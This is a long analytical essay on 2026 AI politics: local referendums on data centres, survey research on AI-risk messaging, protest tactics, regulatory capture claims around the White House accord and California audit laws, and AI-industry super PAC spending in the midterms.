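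Evans cites a different tracker, which counted 47 measures in November alone, with 44 results for limits, one against and two undecided. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as one measure. Ohio had votes in 18 communities, but Wilmington's residents voted separately on four plots of land, and counting each of those votes would bring the total to 21. Truthout also reports votes in 13 states, while The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists ten by name.

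The 40 votes out of 41 did not all produce bans. At least seven of the votes were advisory, six of them in Illinois, so officials can ignore those results. Many binding measures apply only to sites that would use more than 25 megawatts, or last only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters supported a measure that lets developers build but requires those who accept tax incentives to provide a financial guarantee.

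These places also aren't typical of the country. Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculate in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77% of about 266,000 votes went to the restrictive side. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes were held where residents were already angry enough to collect signatures. In an October poll of all Ohio adults, reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), a much smaller majority, 55%, opposed having a data centre in their community.

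The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where construction had already begun. About three-quarters of voters there rejected extra checks on industrial projects. *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) reports that the mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and that the developer might have tried to take its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue. Once a community depends on a data centre's taxes, its residents have a reason to defend the data centre. A wider ban can also override local opinion. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium partly because the town of Jay wanted its project.

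### Extinction, or jobs, children and bills

Campaigners who want to slow frontier AI disagree about how to use public anger. Some think they should talk about harms close to people's lives, and others think they should say openly that AI might kill everyone.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate them all as compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

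Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to connect an AI takeover with anything they have experienced. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a central finding of the theory behind the first explanation, which makes it less secure. The third seems more plausible, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

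The experiment measured which messages people preferred, but no participant had to sign or attend anything, so it doesn't show which messages would make people act. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message could lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications and already favoured a campaign about everyday harms. They also left out electricity bills and water, which would soon draw crowds to town hall meetings.

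In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, measuring their willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI, including environmental harm. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in both studies, which makes that result more convincing, but their results differ on how effective a message about job losses would be. This might be because one study was British and the other American, or because choosing a message is different from acting on it.

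Warning people about catastrophic risks from AI need not distract them from its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' attention and funding. A legislative committee that spends its year on chatbots for children, for example, may have no time left for frontier models.

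Canvassers' reports from 2026 suggest that many people will listen to a warning about AI catastrophe, but that few will bring up the subject themselves. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter knocked on doors in northern Florida and asked people about the problems in their lives. He told Capital B that they brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. A volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, raised AI first and found voters surprisingly willing to discuss losing control of it. But the volunteer was canvassing a highly educated district, and some voters may have understood "losing control" to mean that companies would misuse AI, rather than that AI would escape human control.

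Nate Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for naming the fear of extinction openly. Hiding it is dishonest, and people notice. Hiding it is also unnecessary, because officials take the subject seriously when someone raises it directly. Measures against deepfakes or job losses wouldn't stop superintelligence. And there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to an unfamiliar one.

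Soares's evidence about officials comes mostly from his own conversations, and he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians supports him, but a politician in a private briefing has more time to follow the argument than a stranger reading a leaflet. His third reason is the strongest. A movement that demands cleaner and quieter data centres may get them while companies train the same models inside.

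His argument about honesty is a strong objection to someone who fears extinction but pretends to care mainly about water. It does not count against an alliance in which farmers talk about water, parents about chatbots and AI researchers about extinction, as long as each group gives its real reasons. John Sherman, who runs a campaign group called GuardRail Now, openly told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination".

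### Protest, disruption and violence

It is hard to tell whether protests change politics, because large ones tend to happen where opinion is already changing. Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem by studying the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, when rain kept people at home in some places but not in others, more or less by chance. Places with dry weather had larger rallies and, at the 2010 elections, more Republican votes. Protests can therefore do more than reveal what people already think, although the Tea Party also had money, sympathetic media and a major party to work through.

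Moderate groups may gain support when more disruptive ones make them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) had people read about invented animal-rights and climate movements. When one faction used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, support for the moderate faction rose. A faction with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar in Britain after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though this was a survey rather than an experiment. Blockades by Stop AI might likewise help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

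The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. He found that Democrats gained votes near nonviolent protests, whereas violent protests shifted attention towards crime and disorder and probably moved white voters to the Republicans.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but many people on social media celebrated it. The same month, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". If Wasow's findings apply to AI, such attacks will hurt the cause even when no campaign group was involved.

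### Whether blocking buildings can govern frontier AI

Local governments can't require a company to test its AI models, and even their power to block data centers is limited. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review adds that new limits could raise the value of existing sites, since their owners would face less competition.

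Developers can also move. Suppose towns blocked three of ten planned data centres of the same size, and developers built two of the three elsewhere in the country. The country would lose a tenth of the planned capacity, and those two would open late. That might slow AI a little, especially if delays spread, but companies would decide which work to cut, and they could keep training frontier models and cut something less important to them.

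The industry's response so far suggests that public pressure affects only data centres. The day after the election, a group of data-centre developers promised to operate openly, invest in their communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. Google said it would stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Amazon promised cleaner backup generators. These are real concessions, but none affects how a company tests or releases a model.

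Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of March 2026 would connect the two issues by stopping the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Companies that wanted to build would have a reason to accept such a law. A national pause would also prevent them from moving projects to another state, though not to another country.

Opposition to nuclear power shows how much local resistance can achieve. In the 1980s, a utility company finished the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island at a cost of about $6 billion. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, federal rules required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in a plan. In 1989 the utility agreed to close Shoreham, which had never sold power commercially, and customers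 paid most of the cost through their electricity bills. The region kept burning fossil fuels, and Germany's later nuclear closures showed that pollution from these fuels kills people too.

American nuclear construction collapsed partly because of protests, but also because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected while interest rates and building costs rose. AI companies have fast-growing demand and investors eager to pay for more computing power, so local resistance would have to be much stronger to have the same effect.

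The danger from a reactor is also mostly local, so closing Shoreham protected the people of Long Island from an accident there. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids the noise and the strain on its water supply, but a dangerous model trained in another state could still harm its residents.

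## What elite capture is and how to recognise it

Companies and a few officials decide how to test and release frontier models, and keeping a data centre out of a town doesn't change that. Critics often say that a small group has captured AI policy, but they disagree about which group. Campaigners accuse AI companies, the president's former AI adviser has accused Anthropic, and opponents of regulation accuse the charities that fund work on AI safety. Most of these critics would gain if people believed them, so judging their claims requires a clear definition of capture and a test for it.

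### Where the idea comes from

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and gains most from it. Many people had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. One of Stigler's examples was the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. By Olson's logic, the airlines had far more reason to organise than their passengers did.

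In Stigler's examples, regulation harms the public by keeping newcomers out. Later scholars also count rules that are too weak as capture, and weak rules are the more common worry about AI.

Development economists use "elite capture" for a related problem. Many poorer countries have handed public programmes to local governments, and Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee (2000) asked whether landlords and other local elites would take the benefits. In their model, two parties compete for votes, and campaign money can sway voters who are poorly informed. Capture becomes more likely when fewer voters are informed and when the rich are better organised. Local governments may do better or worse than national ones on either count, so neither level is always less prone to capture.

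Capture can also be real but small. Vivi Alatas and colleagues found that relatives of local leaders in Indonesia were more likely to receive some welfare benefits. Yet they calculated that ending this favouritism would have increased the programmes' overall gains by less than 1%.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses the term more widely in *Elite Capture* (2022), applying it to knowledge, public attention and protest movements. Advantaged people tend to be present when decisions are made, and they then steer shared projects towards their own interests, often without planning to. An AI executive, a professor and a charity's lobbyist at the same Washington dinner might disagree about every bill and still share an outlook that few other people have. The idea is a useful warning for any movement that claims to speak for the public. But someone is always present when decisions are made, so a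 claim of capture in this wide sense is hard to disprove.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people blame capture for almost any failure of regulation without looking closely at the evidence. Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is stricter. Capture occurs when the industry's "intent and action" repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show three things:

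- what the public interest required;
- that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- that the industry's own action caused the move.

Scholars have often skipped these steps when citing a letter from 1892 as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railways did, and that it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. But as Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected, not what the commission went on to do.

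Firms' motives are just as easy to misread. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust rule once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that they now liked the rule because it kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because the public supports it or because American law is hard to change.

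Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann came closer to proof in a study of American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, especially in years when those companies were recruiting, and these patents were of lower quality. The benchmark is fairly clear here because an examiner should apply the same standard to every applicant.

AI policy has no such benchmark. In ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the laws Congress has passed, then rating capture from weak to strong by how far industry has pulled policy away from those laws. But Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, and companies can influence a law while legislators are writing it. Critics can still name their own benchmark, provided they do so before looking at the result and also apply it to their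 own side.

### Lobbying, agreement and expertise

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and capture is one possible result. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, stress that industry can lobby successfully for a policy that benefits the public, and that governments can make bad policy without industry influence, neither of which is capture.

Officials may also agree with a company because the company is right, as when a bank regulator and an AI developer both want to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. However, lobbyists can help to create agreement. Wendy Li's *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) describes how lobbyists working on digital trade rules in international agreements took ideas that officials already held and extended them to new questions. Officials then used the extended ideas in their own research and in law,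 and the apparent consensus hid other options. An outsider can look for an issue on which the officials' stated principles would cost the industry money, and see whether the officials stick to those principles.

Reliance on industry expertise is the hardest thing to tell apart from capture, because governments can't regulate AI well without it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that three features make the technology industry especially prone to capture: it changes quickly, its companies know much more than their regulators, and a few of them control most of the resources. Lawmakers often get their expertise from the dominant companies, much as they relied on managers in Culpepper's takeover cases. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime specialists to a congressional hearing, where they mixed useful information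 with points that suited their employer.

Lobbyists sell access as well as expertise. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, although they knew just as much about policy, so clients had evidently been paying for access. *Regulatory Capture*, a law journal article, similarly describes captured officials as responding to who is speaking instead of the merits of the argument. An official who can check a company's claims, or ask someone independent to check them, can use the company's expertise with much less risk.

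### What 17 interviews found

Most of the influence that matters leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues asked people who see it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, from government, universities, think tanks and other civil-society groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of industry influence that the experts most often called important.

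| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet policymakers privately and at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply computing power that the labs lack |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
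| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians echo technology executives because they want to be close to them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and host events with news organisations |

Academic capture can affect even the industry's critics. At a conference on fairness in AI, one interviewee asked a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

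Despite all this, most interviewees did not think American AI policy reflected capture, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, which is what Stigler had in mind.

The table shows how often interviewees mentioned each channel, and one mentioned 15 times may have changed policy less than one mentioned seven times. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, so some people may have named channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Interviews like these are good evidence that companies try to influence policy in particular ways, but poor evidence that these attempts change policy, because a staffer rarely knows what would have happened without them.

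The interviews also took place when no rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Several experts expected more officials to leave for industry once such rules existed, because companies would pay well for people who had helped write them.

### What 100 news articles found

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and complaining that rules are unfair. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They argue that policymakers and the public should treat the problem as an emergency.

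Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Reuters may miss a good deal of lobbying, which usually happens in private. But the researchers had picked their articles because they were about this kind of problem, so the 40% figure can't show how common lobbying is.

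Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44 and agreed on none for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases where one of them found the evidence too weak. This is a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but so much initial disagreement suggests that another team would have reached a different total.

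The 249 instances also can't all be counted as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. One of the most frequent mechanisms was disregard for existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A company that breaks a law may be relying on weak enforcement, but it has not persuaded legislators to write the law it wanted. The coders also recorded arguments used to justify capture, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation. Regulation sometimes does, and a minister can reach that view without being lobbied.

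Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or link any mechanism to its effect on the rules, so their list is most useful as a guide to where to look. One of their examples is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues said he lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt the company. The final law spares open-source models, which Mistral was known for, from some duties. It is uncertain whether O's lobbying caused this, because the French government had its own reasons to protect a national champion. Only drafts, meeting records and negotiators' testimony could show how much difference he made.

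### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it has no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

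If the public interest requires that somebody outside a company can stop it from releasing a dangerous model, the accord falls well short, because an auditor who finds a serious fault can only report it. But nobody in Washington could stop a release before the accord either. The system Trump had ordered in June for the government to examine frontier models before release was also voluntary. The accord moved policy away from the public interest only if it took the place of a binding law that would otherwise have passed, which is possible but hard to show.

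It is also unclear whether the companies led Trump to choose a voluntary approach. He had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, so he may have needed no persuading. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the signatories, had publicly urged Congress on 9 September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. OpenAI risked little by asking if it expected Congress to do nothing, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less keen on regulation in private than in public.

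The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The accord's text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Voluntary rules can be a result of public pressure as well as a way to escape it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where environmental groups had more members, apparently to head off stricter laws. Both sides can gain, because the public gets cleaner air without a political fight. However, emissions are much easier to check than AI models. The accord resembles the light supervision Olney recommended to the railways, but it will be easier to judge once Congress considers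 a bill to make it binding and the signatories have to support or oppose it.

### California's audit laws

Three weeks before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, both of which OpenAI supported. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which California recognises some auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register.

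A company's support for a law that regulates its industry looks suspicious, and two details of California's AI audit laws could add to that suspicion. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require any AI company to have an audit, but that an audit can help it to limit its legal liability for harm. A large company could therefore buy some protection from lawsuits that a small one couldn't afford. The register of auditors is also a reason for suspicion, since Stigler thought that occupations often seek licensing to keep out competitors, though the auditors may gain more from it than the AI companies do.

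The sponsors reply that the laws make companies less powerful. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't let industry "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors must not have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and must not evaluate their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible for a system at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. The industry was also divided. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate set of Californian standards.

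The charge of capture fails because the laws don't seem to have moved policy away from the public interest. California previously let anyone call themselves an AI auditor, and now it will have rules about who may do so. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing auditors inside frontier AI companies. A company that had captured the state would probably not have wanted these changes, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will admit outside evaluators.

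Capture could still happen later. If audits are voluntary, a company can avoid a strict auditor, and auditors who depend on a few clients have a reason to be lenient. Regulators would see this if auditors found few serious faults in models that later caused harm.

### Whether safety warnings are meant to burden rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

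The economics behind this charge is sound. If a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million loses half. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that established companies can gain customers or raise prices by increasing their rivals' costs in this way. It also draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. Sincere campaigners can persuade lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a danger, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the rules that follow. Anthropic could therefore make money from its warnings even if they are honest.

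Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is strong evidence against Sacks's theory, because a law can do little to hold back small rivals that it exempts. Most of Anthropic's large competitors had also fought SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, although Sacks's theory suggests they should have welcomed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

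Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also doubted that AI companies wanted such barriers. One said the companies hadn't yet made money from their products, which is much less true today. The other said the billion-dollar cost of training a frontier model already kept newcomers out. That is still a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't apply to rivals that release cheaper open models. Sacks's charge would be more convincing against a company that wanted to restrict those models without good evidence of danger.

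A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its warning is true. Many scientists with no stake in Anthropic have given similar warnings. Sacks has interests of his own as an investor, and accusations of capture can also benefit an industry. The sociologist Laura Adler has described how critics of Boston's taxi rules presented the rules as a product of capture, which helped to justify deregulation when companies such as Uber arrived.

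### Donors and fellowships

Opponents of regulation make a similar charge against the donors behind AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2023 Politico reported that some of these fellows were working on AI policy, and highlighted the donor's ties to leading AI companies. Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy and used to help run it, is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company.

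Horizon says in its defence that it takes no policy positions, that donors don't choose its fellows and that the offices where fellows work direct what they do. Technology companies also pay for advisers in Congress, so the objection that a free adviser from a safety charity threatens democracy would also apply to one from Microsoft. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation.

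Most of these donors don't belong to the regulated industry, so unless they are acting for Anthropic, their influence is not regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. It could be elite capture in Táíwò's sense, since a few rich people may be deciding which dangers officials worry about. Americans worry more about privacy and jobs than about extinction, and a well-funded network could lead officials in Washington to worry more about extinction.

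There is little sign that the network has captured federal policy. Trump scrapped Biden's order, and the accord leaves safety to the companies. The network is also heavily outnumbered, since industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, so they didn't test the charge against donors. Their lead author was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Birhane's laboratory also has money from foundations, including part of the Omidyar Group. Readers should know about these grants for the same reason they should know who pays a company's academic allies, but the grants don't discredit either study.

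### Remedies and the evidence for them

Carpenter and Moss observe that people who allege capture often want to abolish the regulator. Abolition would be an odd response to capture by companies that want less regulation. Wei and colleagues instead suggest ways to make capture harder, mostly taken from their interviews and from research on other industries.

**Public expertise.** A government that employs its own specialists can check what companies tell it. A policy brief from Mila, the Montreal AI institute, notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. Evidence from American states suggests that hiring them is worthwhile. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with less staff and time were more likely to copy bills drafted by ALEC, a business-backed group. This is only a correlation, but a lack of time to write bills is a plausible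 reason for copying them.

**Independent funding.** The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings might be checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories polluted less. Several things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. California's laws have rules against conflicts of interest, but the accord lets each company choose its own evaluator.

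Disclosure rules can require officials to publish their meetings, and researchers and advisers to name their funders. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that this would be enough, and an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues shows how it can backfire. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't correct for it enough. Disclosure is more useful to investigators than to the person receiving the advice, because investigators need records of drafts and meetings to show that an industry's action changed a policy.

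**Limits on moves between government and industry.** The patent study suggests that officials may favour a future employer. But Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator and found evidence that the prospect of a private job made them tougher, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. The findings may differ because companies seeking patents want lenient examiners, while law firms want lawyers who win. An AI company might hire a tester for either leniency or skill. A long ban on such moves would also make it harder for governments to attract the specialists they need, so a shorter ban covering only the companies an official has dealt with is easier to defend.

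## Election spending by AI companies and investors

Companies that want to influence AI rules can spend money on elections as well as on lobbying officials. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of AI donors reportedly spent more than $100 million between them, one to keep regulation light and the other to make it stricter. Both had embarrassing defeats. Those defeats alone don't show how much influence the donors gained, because donors can change what legislators do without changing who wins.

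### How a super PAC can punish a politician

American companies can't give money directly to candidates for Congress, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of 2010 they have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which buy their own advertisements for or against candidates. Each super PAC must certify to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), under penalty of perjury, that it did not coordinate this spending with a candidate. It must also name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit group that keeps its own donors secret.

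The cryptocurrency industry showed how one industry could use these rules. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. Fairshake also supported friendly candidates in both parties so that it would have allies whichever party controlled Congress.

Fairshake's advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a guide to political donors. They can attack a candidate over anything voters dislike, so they can work even if voters disagree with the industry or don't know that it paid for them. Other politicians know who paid and may decide that opposing the industry isn't worth the risk.

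### The two AI networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and was openly modeled on Fairshake, whose former spokesman, Josh Vlasto, is one of its two leaders. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on FEC filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network wants a single set of light national rules that would override stricter state laws.

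The news site The Intercept found that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants AI companies to disclose more about their frontier models, supports limits on exports of advanced chips and opposes preemption of state laws. It too has separate super PACs for each party and a non-profit arm, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Scripps News reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

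According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept analysis (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money. The condition on Anthropic's gifts makes less difference than it seems to, because if one donor pays for all of a group's public education, the group can spend everyone else's money on elections.

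Those other donors are hard to identify. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which also uses FEC filings, shows that Public First's Democratic super PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About three-quarters of that came from Public First Action, so the filings name that group but not the donors who funded it.

The industry also spends money outside these two networks that the federal figures do not include. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, reports that Meta was putting $65 million into super PACs for state elections, to oppose lawmakers who support AI regulation.

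### Why the success rates are misleading

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. The difference in success rates is almost no evidence of which network used its money better.

Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates who were likely to win anyway, many of them in safe seats and without much of a record on AI. For example, it backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Julia Letlow in Louisiana in the Republican Senate primaries. Fox News (2026) described both as frontrunners, and both had Trump's support. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still have a success rate of 83%. Public First backed fewer candidates and put about a quarter of its money into one difficult primary.

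The spending totals are not very comparable either. NDTV Profit reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, but the second figure comes from Public First itself. Sledge's analysis of FEC records accounts for only about half of the combined $117 million. It found $50.7 million spent on the primaries, plus $7.4 million by Leading the Future and $1.1 million by Public First on the general election up to 26 October, according to HR NEWS. The rest probably includes spending on state races, running costs, issue advertisements and the final week of the campaign.

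A candidate who wins with a network's support may still not owe it much. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for Bellingcat, studied more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another campaign promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future also backed, as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who chose either man for those reasons were not endorsing light AI rules, and McAdams has since called for federal guardrails.

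In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state regulation. Public First had also run advertisements for him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The attack on Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety bills to pass a state legislature. When Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire from his Manhattan seat, Bores ran in the Democratic primary, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. According to Newsday, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI.

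By March, Leading the Future had spent almost $2 million on attacks against Bores. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll that nevertheless put him on 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg. The poll came from Public First Action, which supported Bores, and the leads are too small to mean much.

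Both networks then spent far more. FEC filings collected by Transformer show that Think Big eventually spent $8.16 million against Bores, while Public First's Democratic super PAC spent $15.03 million for him. Sledge's earlier total of $21.3 million for both networks implies a lower figure of about $13 million for Bores, perhaps because some filings came in later. Transformer also reports that two smaller committees had spent almost $2.5 million more on his side by early June.

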